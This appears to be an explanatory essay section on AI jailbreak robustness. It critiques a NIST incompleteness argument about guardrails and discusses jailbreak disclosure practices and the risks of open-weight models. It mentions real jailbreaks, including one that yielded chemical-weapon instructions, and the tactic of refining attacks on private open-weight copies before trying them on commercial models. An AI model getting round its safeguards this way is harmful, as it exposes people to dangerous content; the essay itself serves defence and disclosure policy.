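Apostol Vassilev of NIST, the US standards agency, offers a mathematical argument that no fixed defence can be complete. If he is right, developers have little choice but to keep updating. His paper, *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), appeared in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026. The argument extends the incompleteness theorem of Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 that a finite set of mathematical rules can't prove every true statement.

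The argument concerns a checker, which accepts a statement only if it can verify a proof of it. For prompts of unlimited length, the steps are:

1. A policy forbids infinitely many prompts, because anyone can make a forbidden prompt longer by adding harmless text.
2. Choose a large number *n* and consider the statement "every program that prints prompt *x* is longer than *n* bits". Only finitely many programs are that short, so the statement is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.
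3. Suppose the checker could verify a proof of this statement for some *x*. A program could then search through all forbidden prompts and all proofs until it found one that passed, and print that prompt.
4. This search program needs only about log₂ *n* bits to store *n*, plus a fixed amount for its other instructions. If *n* is a million, storing it takes 20 bits. For large *n*, the whole program is shorter than *n* bits and yet prints *x*, which contradicts the statement.

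The checker therefore can't prove the statement for any forbidden prompt, although it is true of infinitely many. But the statement is about the length of the shortest program that prints the prompt, not whether the prompt is harmful. A safeguard never needs to prove anything of this kind before it blocks a request.

Vassilev nevertheless concludes that "there are adversarial prompts that will evade any policy". This doesn't follow, because he defines the forbidden prompts as those that the policy blocks. If a filter blocks every prompt, nobody can jailbreak the model behind it, yet the theorem is still true. A filter that allows only 100 approved questions would be nearly as safe. Both filters are finite sets of rules, but they are almost useless. The difficulty is to block harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, and the theorem doesn't cover false positives.

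Real models accept prompts of limited length, and Vassilev gives a separate theorem for them. With a limit, there are finitely many prompts, so a complete table of correct decisions exists in principle. It would be impossibly large. A million tokens is about four million characters, and with 100 possible characters there would be

100^4,000,000 = 10^8,000,000

prompts of that length alone. Nobody could check them all, as Vassilev notes, but this is a limit on computing power and not on logic. His proof also allows for a case in which short programs can print every forbidden prompt. The statement is then false for all of them, so the proof hasn't found the unprovable truth that the theorem promises.

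NIST announced the paper as a proof that no finite set of guardrails is universally robust against adversarial prompts. That may well be true of any model useful enough to sell, but the best evidence for it is the record of broken safeguards, not the paper. Even if it is true, jailbreaks could still be hard to find, and some defences could last a long time. Grape rootstocks have resisted phylloxera for more than 130 years, though no one has proved that they always will.

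Vassilev points out that his proof gives attackers no method for building an attack, and that prompts which beat an old policy may fail against an updated one. He does not claim that patching is futile. His practical advice, as NIST describes it, is to search constantly for new attacks, update the safeguards against them, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when one succeeds. The aim is to make a new exploit require more resources than attackers have. This advice is sound whether or not the theorem supports it.

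### Who tells the developer?

Developers can fix a jailbreak quickly only if they hear about it, and jailbreaks are harder to report safely than crop diseases. A pathologist can publish the discovery of a new fungal race to warn breeders without helping the fungus. Publishing a working jailbreak helps attackers as well as developers, so researchers usually have to report it to the company privately.

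Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that private reporting works badly. They found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (the maker of Grok) excluded jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

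OpenAI and Anthropic accept reports of jailbreaks for biological, chemical and nuclear misuse through bug bounties whose participants must sign non-disclosure agreements. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks it has already fixed. It is unclear whether a participant may warn another company that the same jailbreak works on its model, so a fix at one company may leave others exposed. Anthropic's newer programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 is more open, though it doesn't pay. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic.

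Companies also grade the reports themselves and have reasons to play down their severity. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports, grade them by a common standard, notify every affected company at once and publish how long fixes take. The CERT Coordination Center has done something similar for computer security since 1988, and in July 2026 a group of university researchers released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends the center reports about AI flaws. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, so he has a professional interest in outside testing. Google disagrees with the approach and says jailbreaks need long-term work across several disciplines.

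Testers also have to decide which findings to warn developers about privately. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* treats universal jailbreaks as security vulnerabilities and gives developers advance notice of them. It handles most other problems with a model's behaviour separately.

Reporting a jailbreak doesn't guarantee a lasting fix. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news item, describes one researcher's claims that a jailbreak still worked on Claude with the same prompts after Anthropic had marked it "resolved", and that the company didn't answer his later messages. His account is unconfirmed, but a clearinghouse that retested old jailbreaks could settle such disputes.

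### Models that nobody can recall

Anthropic could suspend Fable 5 for all users because the model ran on servers the company controlled. The developer of an open-weight model can't do this, because people keep the copies they have downloaded. In the exposure formula, the repair time for those copies is infinite, so they stay exposed permanently once someone finds a jailbreak.

Failed safeguards in open-weight models are a more lasting problem than failed resistance in crops. Farmers stop growing a variety when its resistance fails because they lose part of the harvest, but attackers have a strong reason to keep using a model whose safeguards have failed.

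Open-weight models can also weaken the defences of other models, because an attacker can practise on a private copy, where the developer cannot read logs or suspend accounts. *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, a CyberScoop podcast episode from September 2026, discusses jailbreaks that researchers found on small open-weight models and that then worked on leading commercial systems. It is unclear how often this happens, and jailbreaks transferred poorly between the two small models that Bayoumi and colleagues tested. But an attacker can still develop many candidates on a private copy and try only the best ones on the commercial model.

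Wheat growers had a comparable problem with barberry, on which stem rust produces new combinations of genes outside the wheat field, but they could remove the bushes. Nobody can delete a model's weights from every computer that holds them, so a developer has to decide before release whether the model would be acceptably safe with no working safeguards.
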